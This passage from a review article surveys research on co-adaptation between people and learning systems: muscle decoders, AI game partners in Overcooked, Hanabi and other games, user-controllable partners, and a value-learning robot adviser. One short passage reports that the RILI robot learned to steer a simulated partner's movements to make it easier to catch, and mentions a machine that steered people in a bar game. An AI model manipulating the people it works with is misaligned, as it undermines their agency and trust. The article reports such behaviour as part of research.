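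A rate that changes over time might avoid some of these trade-offs. *Model and experiments to optimize co-adaptation in a simplified myoelectric control system* found in simulations that a low rate made adaptation slow and incomplete, while a higher rate sped it up but amplified noise. The researchers then tested a variable rate meant to combine the advantages of both. It is not obvious when the rate should be high. A decoder that adapts quickly at the start gives beginners some control sooner, which may keep them interested. But Madduri also suggests that the rate may need to be much lower early on, while people are still trying out gestures.

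Another approach is to allow for the person's learning when updating the decoder. Merel, Fox and colleagues, in *A multi-agent control framework for co-adaptation in brain-computer interfaces*, found that an update rule that accounted for the user's adaptation improved co-adaptation in simulations. An ordinary refit fits the decoder to the person's behaviour over the last 20 seconds, which may already be out of date.

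Designers can also penalise change directly. Madduri penalised the size of the weights, which did not stop the decoder from moving between two equally small sets of weights. In a doctoral thesis from the same laboratory, *Feature Selection and Decoder Design for Closed-loop Neural Interface Learning*, Li (2026) simulated an interface that had to choose which of many neural signals to use. Many signals carried the same information, so an ordinary method kept switching between equally good sets. Each switch brought in signals with outdated weights, which worsened performance. Penalising changes to the selection made it more consistent and improved control. But when the penalty was too strong, the interface could no longer follow real changes in the user's neural activity. The best setting depended partly on how many of the signals were informative.

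The simplest way to keep a decoder steady is to let it learn during a short calibration period and then freeze it. This lets the user practise with a personalised decoder that doesn't change. But calibration captures a beginner's habits, as in the invented example, and the decoder may need recalibrating when the signals drift. *Towards subject-centered co-adaptive brain-computer interfaces based on backward optimal transport* (Peterson, Spagnolo and colleagues, 2025) offers a compromise that keeps the trained classifier fixed and adjusts the new session's data to suit it.

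The person can also be steadier. In a later experiment on muscle control, Li suggested that participants keep the same gestures for at least a minute before trying others, which gave the decoder time to learn them. Earlier, one participant had started unsuccessfully by repeatedly tapping their fingers, a gesture the electrodes did not pick up well. Instruction doesn't always help. Madduri describes a test in which people first practised with a display of 64 spikes, one for each electrode, that grew and shrank with their muscle activity. The researchers hoped the display would teach people which movements the electrodes could detect, but it confused the participants and made their control worse.

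## Game partners that learn from the person they play with

A game partner has to choose its own moves, whereas a muscle decoder carries out a person's intentions. The partner can adapt to the person by changing its weights, the numbers in a neural network that determine its policy, during play. Alternatively, it can keep its weights fixed, work out from recent moves what kind of player the person is, and respond in the way it learned for that kind of player during training. Changing the weights during play can lead to habits that the developers never saw. If the weights are fixed, the partner can only do what training prepared it for, though its behaviour may still change a great deal from one game to the next.

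### A maze that neither player can solve alone

Shafti, Tjomsland and colleagues (2020) used a physical maze to study changing weights in *Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*. A robot arm holds a square tray, 50 cm across, that has a ball on it, two walls with a gap between them, and a hole near one corner. To get the ball into the hole, the players must tilt the tray along two axes. The person controls one axis by tilting a small handheld tray, which cameras track, and the robot controls the other.

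The robot uses soft actor-critic, a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. Five times a second, the software reads the ball's position and speed and the tray's angles and rotation. One network, the actor, assigns a probability to each possible tilt, and the robot picks a tilt at random according to those probabilities. Other networks, the critics, estimate how much reward will follow. The software stores each step and reuses it many times to improve both kinds of network. The goal is to maximise

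*the sum over all steps of: reward − α × log(probability of the chosen tilt)*

The reward is −1 for every step and +10 for reaching the hole, so quick solutions score best. The second term is a bonus for trying unlikely tilts, and the software adjusts its weight, α, during training. This exploration helps the robot discover better moves, but it means even someone who knew the policy perfectly could not predict exactly what the robot would do. For the final tests, the researchers removed the randomness by having the robot always use the average tilt.

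*Human-Robot Collaboration via Deep Reinforcement Learning of Real-World Interactions* (Tjomsland, Shafti and Faisal, 2019) reports a pilot study in which the robot learned from scratch in about 30 minutes. One person trained with it for 45 minutes, and their results became more consistent over that time. But the pair reached the hole even in the first test, when the robot was still moving at random, so some of the success was due to the person.

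Ten people then each trained a robot from scratch for about 30 minutes. Only about ten minutes of that was play, and the software spent much of the rest learning from the stored steps. Each person played ten test games with their robot and ten with a human expert in the robot's place. Five people did about as well with the robot as with the expert, and the other five did worse with the robot. Those five had reached the hole at most once in their first 500 steps, while the others had reached it more than twice. Until the ball first drops into the hole, every step earns the same penalty, so the robot has no information about where the ball should go.

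The comparison favoured the expert, who had helped design the system and whom people played with last, when they had had the most practice. But with only ten games per person, a real difference might not have reached statistical significance.

In the main 2020 experiment, seven new people each began with a copy of a robot policy that the expert had trained for about 15 minutes. This policy moved the ball towards the hole, but only coarsely. Each person then played 80 games of up to 40 seconds, and the robot's weights changed only in the pause after each game. The average success rate rose over the 80 games and was beginning to level off by the end.

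Shafti and colleagues then stopped the robots from learning and had each person play with their own robot and four trained by other people, without saying which was which. Three people did consistently well with their own robot, two did moderately well and two did badly. The three successful players did much worse with a robot trained by one of the pilot participants, but three of the other four did better with that robot than with their own. One of those three, who had made almost no progress with their own robot, scored as well with another pilot participant's robot as anyone did with any robot.

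Learning from one person therefore helped when training went well, but it could leave a struggling player with a worse partner than one trained with a stranger. The robot's short memory may have contributed. It learned from only the last 1,000 steps, so after five full games without success its data contained only penalties.

To compare the robots' policies, the researchers fed each one about 1.27 million combinations of ball and tray positions and speeds. People generally did better with robots whose tilts resembled those of their own robot. They may have learned what tilts to expect, or learned movements that happened to work with that kind of robot. The researchers recorded the scores and the movements of the ball and tray, but they do not report asking players to predict the robot's next tilt.

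### How partners develop private conventions

When two partners learn at the same time, they can settle on habits that work with nobody else. Suppose two software agents are learning to cook together. One happens to step left before fetching a tomato, the other happens to fetch a carrot at that moment, and they earn a reward. Training reinforces both actions until the second agent fetches a carrot only after seeing its partner step left. If a new partner goes straight to the tomatoes, the agent doesn't fetch a carrot because it is still waiting for that step.

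*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in Overcooked, a cooking game that many researchers use to test AI partners. In the standard version, two players move around a small kitchen on a grid. They put onins in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, plate it and carry it to the serving counter for 20 points. They can't stand on the same square, so they can block each other in a narrow passage. In some kitchens each player can work almost independently, while in others neither can make soup alone.

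Biswas and colleagues changed the task so that players had to make one of three salads without talking. Each player supplied one of the two ingredients, so they succeeded only if they chose the same recipe. Agents trained together succeeded every time with each other, but only 18.75% of the time with agents from other training runs. Pairs often failed even when both agents had learned to make the same salad, so choosing different recipes did not explain all the failures.

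A person and a robot that learn together could also develop private conventions. These do no harm as long as both follow them, and may even help the team work well. But a convention fails if the robot keeps learning and stops following it, or if a colleague takes over the person's shift.

### Training against partners that cannot learn back

Biswas and colleagues propose nested training, which has three steps:

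1. Developers write simple partners by hand, each with a fixed way of playing.
2. They train a set of agents with these partners. The agents learn to wait, see which salad the partner has started, and join in.
3. They freeze the waiting agents and train the final agent with them. It learns to take the lead, because its partners will follow.

At each level, only the new agent learns. Its partners are frozen and can't learn to respond to a meaningless step to the left, so the new agent gains nothing by making one. Biswas and colleagues prove that private conventions cannot arise at any level if two main conditions hold. The handwritten partners must have no such conventions, and each new agent must learn a policy that works as well as possible with every partner from the level below. The second condition is hard to meet because training usually finds a good policy rather than the best one.

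The final agent succeeded 82% of the time with unfamiliar software partners that adapted to it, compared with 63% for the same network trained only with the handwritten partners. Nested training also raised the success rates of five other designs, from 35–56% to 68–92%. However, the test partners came from separate training runs of the same method's second step, so nested training had prepared the agents for exactly this kind of partner.

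*Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents designed without nested training kept switching between recipes and never settled when their partners adapted too. If both cooks switch to the other's recipe at the same moment, they still disagree. The final nested agent usually avoided this by committing to a recipe early. It chose before its partner in about 80% of episodes, and when it chose first, the partner adopted its recipe 84% of the time.

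The researchers also had 25 people play ten episodes with the nested agent and ten with PACE, another agent that adapts to its partner. People completed a salad in 79.6% of episodes with the nested agent and 52.0% with PACE (p = .024). Their success rate rose over the five episodes of a round with the nested agent but stayed flat with PACE. They also felt less time pressure with the nested agent (an average NASA-TLX rating of 4.92, compared with 6.64 for PACE) and rated it as more adaptive.

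None of these measures shows whether people could predict which salad the agent would make. Its early commitment should have helped, because a player can infer its plan from the ingredient it is carrying. But committing early also means that the agent usually chooses the salad, which may annoy players who prefer to be in control.

### A library of ready-made partners

The agent completes all its nested training before it meets a person. During play its weights stay fixed, and it adapts using a summary of the interaction so far. A more transparent way to adapt with fixed weights is to prepare several complete policies and switch between them.

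In *Individualized Mutual Adaptation in Human-Agent Teams*, Li, Ni and colleagues built such a library for Team Space Fortress, a game in which two players fly spaceships around a rotating fortress. One player, the bait, flies in close so that the fortress fires. Firing opens the back of its shield, which lets the other player, the shooter, destroy the fortress. The score is the number of fortresses they destroy in a minute.

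The library contains 13 bait policies and 11 shooter policies. The researchers had the baits and shooters play together in advance and recorded each pair's average score. The table shows the results for two baits and two shooters.

| Bait policy | Score with shooter S4 | Score with shooter S9 |
|---|---|---|
| B3 | 8.1 | 2.3 |
| B11 | 5.7 | 3.5 |

B3 is the better partner for someone who plays like S4, but B11 is better for someone who plays like S9. To find out which shooter a person resembles, the software looks at their recent actions and calculates a score for each shooter policy:

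*similarity = average of log(probability that this policy would have chosen the person's action)*

The software picks the highest-scoring policy in its library and looks up that policy's best partner. It never builds a model of the individual, so it needs little data. But if someone plays in a style the library lacks, the software can only match them to the nearest entry.

Li and colleagues first checked the matching with partners that stayed the same. People scored higher when their play was closer to the ideal match for their partner, with a correlation of 0.83 for human shooters and 0.64 for human baits.

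They then compared three kinds of partner over 15 one-minute games, using data from 71 people. The adaptive partner chose a policy before each game based on how the person had played the previous one. The fixed partner kept a single randomly chosen policy. The random partner got a new, randomly chosen policy for every game.

Over the last ten games, human shooters scored 42.3% more with the adaptive bait than with the random one (p = .008). Their lead over shooters with the fixed bait was not significant (p = .122). In a follow-up analysis of shorter periods, shooters with the adaptive bait were significantly ahead in games 6 to 8, but those with the fixed bait then caught up. Human baits did no better with an adaptive shooter than with the others (p = .52). The software hardly adapted to them, because it classed most of them as the same type and chose the same policy 90% of the time.

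The comparison between the fixed and random baits is more informative about predictability. The software picked both kinds of policy at random, so neither should have suited people better on average. Yet people did better with the fixed bait, which Li and colleagues attribute to people learning the habits of one partner. With only 42 human shooters across three groups, some of the difference could be due to which policies people happened to get. The researchers also counted destroyed fortresses and did not ask people to predict the bait's moves. Even so, the result suggests that a partner is more useful if it stays the same long enough for people to learn its habits.

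An earlier version, described in *Adaptive Agent Architecture for Real-time Human-Agent Teaming* (Ni, Li and colleagues, 2021), switched much more often, reconsidering its choice of policy 30 times a second. These adaptive partners did slightly, but not significantly, better than two of the best fixed policies. Partners that based their choice on about the last 27 seconds of play tended to do better than those that used the last five. A longer record contains more evidence about a person's style and should lead to fewer sudden switches, but it also makes the software slower to respond when that style changes.

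### Reading the last five games

A library can give only as many responses as it has entries. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the library with a single network that uses a record of the last five games to choose each move. This is in-context learning, which also lets a language model pick up a new task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. CooT uses the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model.

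Wang and colleagues created training data for CooT by training 36 software cooks with different hidden preferences in Overcooked, along with a partner for each that responded to it as well as possible. CooT was then trained on records of these pairs playing together to predict what the ideal partner would do next. When CooT is paired with a new cook, it starts with an empty record, which fills up as they play.

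With unfamiliar software cooks, CooT improved over the first 15 games and then levelled off. Adjusting a rival agent's weights while it played with each new cook made almost no difference. Its average score across five kitchens was 56.3 with the adjustments and 56.2 without them, compared with 68.8 for CooT. The maze robot did learn by changing its weights, but it had much less to learn. It controlled a single tilt, its networks were small, and the software could reuse each step many times between games.

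Thirty-six people then played eight rounds in a row with each of four partners. They averaged 63.5 points with CooT and 53.0 with the next best, and half chose CooT as the best partner. They rated it only slightly more adaptive than the runner-up (3.1 compared with 2.9). In earlier simulations with software cooks in the same kitchen, CooT had scored slightly less than two of the partners it later beat with people.

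Neither the scores nor the ratings measure how well people could predict CooT's moves. A player might notice that it has started bringing plates at the right moment without knowing what it will do if they change their routine.

### Skills that a player might recognise

In *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) gave an AI partner in the game Overcooked a small set of skills, usually six. One part of the system picks a skill, such as a particular way of moving around the kitchen, based on how the game is going. Another part carries out that skill move by move, and a third determines when it ends. The partner learns the skills by training with a varied group of software cooks.

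In systems like this, the skills often all turn into the same behaviour during training. To prevent this, Ahmad and colleagues add a bonus to the reward:

*bonus = KL(move probabilities under this skill ‖ average move probabilities over all skills)*

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Suppose there are two equally likely skills and two possible moves, left and right. If both skills go left half the time, the bonus is 0. If one goes left 60% of the time and the other 40%, the bonus is about 0.02. If one always goes left and the other always goes right, it is about 0.69.

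The bonus is therefore largest when the skill completely determines the move. This makes the partner easier to anticipate for a player who knows which skill is active, but can make it harder for one who doesn't, because the possible behaviours differ more.

Twenty-four people played a session of about 20 minutes with this partner and another with HiPT, an earlier partner that also uses skills. The new partner's average score was 30% to 75% higher across the five kitchens. The largest percentage gain was in the kitchen with the lowest scores, where the average was 35 points instead of 20, a difference of less than one soup. In the Cramped Room kitchen, the averages were 118 and 80, a difference of nearly two soups.

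Ahmad and colleagues describe the partner's behaviour as predictable, citing a plot in which stretches of play with the same skill form compact clusters. This shows that the partner carries out each skill consistently, but the researchers did not test whether people could recognise a skill or predict the moves that would follow.

### When the person changes strategy

People also change how they play, and a partner that has adapted to their old style then has to adapt again. Wang and colleagues tested this by letting CooT play with one software cook and then replacing that cook with another. One cook tended to keep moving, another tended to stay put, and a third avoided picking up dishes. After a switch, CooT took between one and six games, 3.7 on average, to score as well with the new cook as it did when it played with that cook from the start.

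The length of CooT's memory probably explains the upper end of this range, because after five games with the new cook, the record contains nothing about the old one. When the researchers tried a memory of more than five games, performance got worse, which they attribute to outdated information. They did not run the switching test with people. A person who changes strategy would see the partner struggle for a few games, and might go back to the old strategy before the partner has adapted.

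Parekh and Losey (2022), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, tried to predict how a partner's strategy changes. Their system, RILI, uses the partner's behaviour to infer both their current strategy, such as which block they will add to a tower, and the rule by which it changes, such as avoiding whichever block the robot picked last time. The strategy and the rule are called latent because the robot can't observe them directly. RILI combines the two ways of learning, inferring what kind of partner it faces while continuing to change its weights.

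In simulations, the partner's rule had a 1% chance of changing after each interaction. RILI eventually did about as well as a robot that was told the partner's strategy. Two earlier methods, which assumed that every partner followed the same rule, did little better than a robot with no model of its partner. But RILI needed a lot of practice, which in one of the simulated games meant 30,000 interactions with about 300 partners.

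The researchers also tested RILI with people. In a virtual game of tag, it started with no training and learned while people tried to avoid it. In a tower-building task, a robot arm first trained with simulated partners, then interacted 30 times with each person. RILI earned higher rewards than earlier methods in both tasks.

A rule with a 1% chance of changing at each interaction lasts 100 interactions on average. People may change much more often, and RILI should then do worse, because it infers the rule from only the last four interactions. If the rule changes between the start of those four interactions and the next one, some or all of the robot's evidence is out of date. The chance of this is about 4% when the rule changes 1% of the time, 34% when it changes 10% of the time, and 68% when it changes 25% of the time.

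RILI also learned to influence its partners. In a simulated chase, the partner moved one way around a circle if the robot ended its turn inside the circle, and the other way if it ended outside. RILI learned to alternate between ending inside and outside, which kept the partner near its starting point and made it easier to catch. Like the machine that steered people in the bar game, RILI gained from predicting its partner, but this didn't help the partner predict RILI.

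### Which kind of partner is easier to anticipate

In the maze, Space Fortress and skill experiments, the researchers judged partners by the pair's scores. The tests of CooT and nested training also included players' ratings, but a player can find a partner adaptive without knowing what it will do next. Any conclusion about how predictable the partners are therefore has to come mainly from how the systems work.

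Fixed weights have the advantage that the same recent play leads to the same behaviour, or at least to the same probability of each action. If a player returns to an earlier style, CooT should return to its earlier responses within a few games. A robot that has changed its weights may have lost those responses. Developers can also test a fixed network with many kinds of player before release, whereas each maze robot ended up with a different policy that nobody had tested.

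However, players have to know what the partner is responding to, which can be difficult even when the weights are fixed. Few people could remember their last five games well enough to work out why CooT has started going to a different counter. A partner that chooses from a library of policies has fewer possible behaviours for the player to learn, but it can switch to a completely different policy between games.

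Shih, Ermon and Sadigh (2022), in *Conditional Imitation Learning for Multi-Agent Games*, tried a compromise in which only a small part of the network changes. That part produces a short list of numbers describing the partner, which the network combines with the state of the game to choose a move. After each game, the system adjusts this part to predict the partner's moves better. Fifty people played two 40-second games of Overcooked with this system and with each of four alternatives. In the second game, the system averaged 26 points, significantly more than any of the alternatives, though this is little more than the score for one soup.

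Allowing only a few numbers to change limits how many ways the partner can behave. But those numbers affect every move it makes, so a small adjustment could alter its behaviour anywhere in the kitchen, whereas changing the reserved area of a menu leaves everything else in place.

A partner would probably be easiest to anticipate if it chose from a small library of policies, switched only between games, and showed which policy it had chosen. Players would have only a few policies to learn and would not have to guess which one they were facing. To test this, an experimenter could pause the game at random moments and ask players where the partner will go next, with the policy's name on the screen for only half of them.

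## A cooking-game partner whose behaviour the player sets

A game partner that adapts on its own has to infer what the player wants from how they move. It would be simpler to let the player choose how the partner behaves. The partner could still suit the player, and it should surprise them less because its behaviour would change only when they changed a setting. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) built such a partner for Overcooked and tested how much players valued the control.

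### One policy with several settings

Their method, Behavior Shaping, is a form of reinforcement learning. An ordinary Overcooked agent trains on a shared reward, with each cook earning 1 point for every soup that either of them delivers. Behavior Shaping adds a personal reward for each of three jobs:

*reward = soups delivered by either cook + ω₁ × own deliveries + ω₂ × own onions put in a pot + ω₃ × own soups plated*

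A negative weight turns the reward for that job into a penalty. At the start of each training game, the software draws every weight at random from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The policy receives its weights as input along with the state of the kitchen, so it learns to play differently for each combination. After training, the network stops changing and a person can set the weights by hand.

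McDonald and Gonzalez reduced each weight to three levels for players: "Discourage" (−1), "Neutral" (0) and "Encourage" (1). They also combined plating and delivering into a single setting. When a soup is ready, the AI earns 3 points for plating and delivering it under "Encourage", 1 under "Neutral" and −1 under "Discourage". If the player does both jobs, the AI earns 1 point whatever the setting. The AI should therefore leave the soup to the player under "Discourage" and try to plate and deliver it before the player does under "Encourage".

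The settings are incentives, so the AI can still act against them. They also cover only the jobs the developers anticipated. Ahmad and colleagues' partner discovered skills for itself, but McDonald and Gonzalez wrote the rewards by hand because discovered skills may not match what people expect.

### The policy with its controls hidden

Random weights also make the AI practise with partners that prefer different jobs, which should prepare it for different people. To test this, McDonald and Gonzalez set all the weights to 0, hid the controls and had 59 people compare the policy with one trained by ordinary self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. Each person played a 45-second round with each partner in the same kitchen and then picked a favourite. They did this twice in each of five kitchens.

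Teams with the Behavior Shaping policy delivered significantly more soups in four of the five kitchens, and most players preferred it in those four. In the fifth, the player can only pass supplies and the AI has to do all three rewarded jobs, so varying the weights cannot change how they share the work.

Adjustable settings therefore do not necessarily make a partner worse at the game. However, ordinary self-play is a fairly weak baseline because it tends to produce conventions that a new partner doesn't know. The experiment did not include any of the stronger methods that train an agent with a varied group of partners.

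### Showing the settings and letting players change them

In the main experiment, 116 people played with three versions of the same policy. They chose the controllable partner's settings before each round. The software had picked the fixed partner's settings at random, and players could see but not change them. It had also picked the hidden partner's settings at random, but players could neither see nor change them. Each person played three rounds with each partner in each of two kitchens, and earned a bonus for every soup.

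After each round, players rated how strongly they agreed that the partner was predictable, effective and enjoyable to work with. The researchers converted the ratings to a 21-step scale. The table shows the estimated differences in points, after allowing for the score, the kitchen and the settings.

| Comparison | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings shown, compared with hidden | +1.76 | +0.39 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
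| Player's own settings, compared with hidden | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
| Player's own settings, compared with fixed settings shown | +0.01 (not significant) | +0.94 | +0.83 |
| Each extra soup | +0.90 | +1.25 | +1.23 |

Players found the partner more predictable when they could see its settings, even though its policy was the same and only the display differed. Showing the settings raised perceived predictability about as much as delivering two more soups did. Letting players choose the settings added almost nothing to perceived predictability, but it made the partner seem more effective and enjoyable at the same score. When players could pick any of the three partners for a final round, they chose the controllable one most often in every kitchen.

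An increase of 1.76 points is less than a tenth of the scale, and part of it may come from the instructions. The researchers told players that the hidden partner's behaviour was "unspecified", which could lower players' ratings of its predictability before it moved. They also didn't ask players to forecast the AI's moves. Someone who reads "Onions in Pot: Encourage" may feel well informed without knowing which pot the AI will go to next.

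Players also rated how well the partner had followed its visible settings. Each one-point drop in this rating went with a drop in rated effectiveness of 0.55 points if the settings were fixed and 0.73 points if players had chosen them. The pattern for enjoyment was similar. Departures from the settings also made the partner seem less predictable, but by about the same amount in both cases. People who set a partner's behaviour apparently hold it to a higher standard, so an unreliable control may be a poor feature to offer. But the same player gave all the ratings for a round, and one who enjoyed it may simply have rated everything highly.

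The experiment compared control with no control, so it doesn't show whether players would prefer control to automatic adaptation. But players in the study by Wang and colleagues liked CooT, which adapts by itself, more than any other partner. Their written comments mentioned its adaptive behaviour nine times, more often than any other partner's.

Setting this partner's behaviour takes only two quick choices, far less work than customising a menu, but the player has to know what to ask for and cannot change the choices until the next round.

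### Did players choose predictability?

McDonald and Gonzalez also looked at which settings players chose for the final round. They expected players who wanted a predictable partner to encourage one job and discourage the other. A partner with those settings should spend most of its time on one job, which lowers the entropy of its behaviour, meaning that the behaviour is spread less evenly over the possibilities.

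For example, if a partner divides its actions evenly between onions and deliveries, the entropy is 1 bit and a player who guesses its next job is right half the time. If it spends 90% of its actions on onions, the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits and a player who always guesses "onions" is right 90% of the time.

In three of the five kitchens, players favoured opposite settings, even though other settings scored as well or better on average. In a fourth, they were split between opposite settings and encouraging everything, and neither was the best option. In the kitchen where the AI has to do all the cooking, most players sensibly encouraged everything. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as some indication that people valued predictability over their score.

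But players may not have known that they were giving anything up. The two controls had three levels each, which made nine combinations, and players had only three rounds in each kitchen to try them. A player who had tried three at most could easily have missed a better one, whereas the researchers could see the average score for all nine.

Players might have had other reasons to choose opposite settings. Dividing the work keeps the two cooks out of each other's way. Some players may also just like delivering soup, which would give them a good reason to discourage the AI from doing it, however predictable the AI is.

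Entropy is also a doubtful measure of predictability because it ignores the state of the kitchen. A partner that always fills the pot, waits for the soup and then delivers it does several jobs, but anyone who can see the pot can predict its next step. The researchers had ratings that could have helped, but they don't report whether players found the partner more predictable with opposite settings.

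### Rule-based and learned partners in Hanabi

Players have a stronger reason to want a predictable partner in the card game Hanabi. Two players try to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each can see the other's cards but not their own, and they can communicate only by giving a limited number of hints, such as pointing out all the red cards in the other's hand. A good hint often means more than its literal content, so a player who learns that a card is red has to work out whether their partner wants them to play it or keep it.

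Siu, Peña and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, had 29 people play three games with each of two AI partners without telling them which was which. SmartBot follows hand-written rules. Other-Play learned through reinforcement, using a method designed to help it work with strangers by avoiding private conventions. The researchers expected people to prefer Other-Play and score higher with it.

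The scores did not differ significantly (p = .709), but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They also trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better player. Three people scored 24 out of a possible 25 in at least one game with Other-Play. All three expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot, even though their total scores over three games were 20 to 35 points lower with it than with Other-Play.

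Players disagreed about which partner caused more mental workload. Their comments suggest that some found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up on working with it, so a low workload rating can reflect poor teamwork. One player complained that Other-Play threw away the information they gave it.

MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, an article about the study, reports that players found Other-Play unpredictable. But the questionnaire measured predictability only by asking about reliability. After individual games, players' answers did not differ significantly between the partners, though in the final comparison they called SmartBot more reliable. People may call a partner unreliable because they can't predict its moves or because they expect bad ones.

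The difference between experts and novices is better evidence that expectations mattered. The 19 people who considered themselves experienced rated Other-Play much lower than the ten novices did, but the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. SmartBot uses conventions common among human players, so experts could use what they already knew. Novices had fewer expectations for Other-Play to violate. Other-Play's training does not always prevent private conventions. Some versions use a colour hint to signal the discarding of a player's fifth card, which a person would need many games to work out.

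*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) found a similar preference among 94 students, who each played two games with another person, two with a rule-based partner and two with a learned one. On a six-point scale of how cooperative the partner seemed, the person averaged 4.1, the rule-based partner 3.7 and the learned partner 2.4. On the question about predictability, the person and the rule-based partner both averaged 3.7, and the learned partner averaged 2.3.

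However, the learned partner had trained only with that same rule-based partner, and Attig and colleagues note that agents trained with one partner usually make more mistakes with others. The learned partner's low ratings may be due as much to poor play as to unpredictability.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), a larger follow-up to the original Hanabi study, tested several partners with 241 people, who rated some of the learned partners above the rule-based ones. This makes it hard to conclude that people prefer handwritten rules in general. The higher-rated learned partners had trained with Off-Belief Learning. At its first level, this method produces an agent that relies only on the information in the game and does not infer hidden meanings from its partner's moves. That may make a learned partner easier for people to understand, though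 the ratings alone cannot confirm it.

The follow-up also found that the team's score only weakly predicted which partners people liked. Partners with more varied actions tended to get higher ratings, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people want a partner to stick to one kind of action. This is only a correlation across a few partners. In Hanabi, a partner that only gave hints would be easy to predict but would soon run out of hints.

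### Partners that leave the player something to do

Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, changed how an AI partner treated the person while keeping most of its planning the same. In their game, a person and an AI each steer a marker to catch moving targets worth different numbers of points, and both scores count towards a team total. The researchers wrote five versions of the AI and analysed data from 287 people, who each played three-minute rounds with two of the versions. The table shows how often people preferred each version to the other one they played with.

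| Partner | What it does | Preferred, up to 5 targets at once | Preferred, up to 15 targets at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Goes for the best targets, whatever the player is doing | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Avoids targets that the player is about to catch | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Like Omit, but stays in the half of the area away from the player | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Like Omit, but pauses between targets to match the player's pace | 50% | 54% |
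| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but goes for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

The Ignorant partner scored the most points itself. With few targets, its teams also had the highest total, slightly above that of Omit's teams. With many targets, Omit's teams scored slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. People strongly disliked the partner that ignored them even when it helped the team, and a more considerate partner lowered the team's score only slightly or not at all.

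A large gap between the person's score and the AI's score predicted which partner people would choose, but neither score did on its own. People minded falling behind the AI more than getting ahead of it. When targets were scarce, they avoided partners that took targets they were already chasing. These results support the suspicion that Overcooked players may have chosen opposite settings to keep a worthwhile job for themselves.

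Predictability explains little of the difference between these partners, because people gave all five similar ratings for how well they understood the AI's intentions. Cross-hairs on the display probably helped by showing which target the AI was chasing, so players could see its immediate plan even if they didn't know the rule behind it. Like the settings on the Overcooked screen, the cross-hairs give people information about the partner without changing what it does, but they show its next move instead of a general tendency.

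Mayer and colleagues also made the AI's plans more stable. All five partners kept recalculating the best sequence of up to three targets, but switched only if a new plan was worth at least 20% more points. A partner pursuing a plan worth 20 points would ignore one worth 23 and switch to one worth 24. In pilot tests, people found the AI erratic with a lower threshold and rigid with a higher one. An AI teammate that learns could similarly ignore improvements to its policy that are too small to be worth the disruption. The right threshold would probably depend on how long the person needs to get used to a change.

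### Learning before play and learning during play

Mayer and colleagues cite the original Hanabi study as evidence that people prefer "non-adaptive, rule-based agents" to learned ones because rule-based agents are predictable. But Other-Play had finished training before the experiment and didn't learn from the people it played with, so its policy was as fixed as SmartBot's. The same is true of the other learned partners in the Hanabi studies and of the Overcooked partner with adjustable settings.

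These experiments can therefore help show how much people value a predictable partner, but they do not measure what is lost when a partner changes. A fixed partner with strange habits may become easier to work with as people get to know it. In the original Hanabi study, scores rose significantly from the first set of three games to the second, even though players had switched partners, probably because they were getting better at the game. They played only three games with each partner, so they had little time to learn Other-Play's habits.

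The Delay partner is a small exception, because it adjusted its pauses to an average of the player's last five response times. It was about as popular as the average partner. When targets were scarce, players scored more points with it than with any other partner. It adapted only how soon it set off, and the cross-hairs still showed where it was going.

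## A robot adviser that learns its partner's priorities

*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) tested an adviser that, unlike the learned Hanabi partners, keeps learning during the task. It learns only one number, which represents how much a person cares about one goal compared with another. In one of the paper's two experiments, people trusted this adviser more than advisers that kept their own priorities, and they found the work less demanding with it.

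### A search with two conflicting goals

Participants lead a soldier through 40 sites in a simulated town where gunmen may be hiding. Before each site, a drone reports the chance of a threat. The adviser then recommends either sending in an armoured robot or going in without it, and the participant makes the final choice. The armoured robot takes about 15 seconds to deploy and prevents any injury. Without it, the soldier loses 5 points of health if there is a gunman inside. The team should finish quickly and keep the soldier healthy, but each participant decides which matters more.

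The adviser represents a person's priorities by a weight, w, between 0 and 1:

*reward at a site = −w × health lost − (1 − w) × time lost*

In simulations of the same mission, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, set the penalties for an injury and for a deployment at 10 units each. If p is the chance of a threat, the armoured robot is then worth sending when w, the weight on health, is greater than 1/(1 + p). This threshold is about 0.59 at a site with a 70% chance of a threat and 0.77 at a site with a 30% chance. It never falls below 0.5, so someone who weighs health and time equally should never send the robot.

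### What a rejected recommendation reveals

The adviser works out w from the person's choices, using a method called Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. It starts with a probability for each possible weight and revises these probabilities after every site, depending on how well each weight explains what the person did. The calculation assumes that people sometimes follow advice simply because they trust it, and otherwise decide for themselves:

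*chance of accepting = t + (1 − t) × q*

*chance of rejecting = (1 − t) × (1 − q)*

Here t is the person's trust in the adviser, from 0 to 1, and q is the chance that they would have picked the recommended action anyway. The better the action serves their own priorities, the higher q is.

Suppose the adviser assigns equal probability to a person being hurried (w = 0.4) or cautious (w = 0.8), and the person's trust is 0.6. It recommends going in without the armoured robot at a site with a 70% chance of a threat. With the simulation's costs, a hurried person deciding alone would go in without the robot 96% of the time, and a cautious person 3% of the time. If the person rejects the advice, the probability that they are cautious rises from 50% to 96%. If they accept it, the probability falls only to 38%, because a cautious person might have accepted out of trust. The adviser therefore learns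 much more from disagreement than from agreement, and little from the agreement of someone who trusts it completely.

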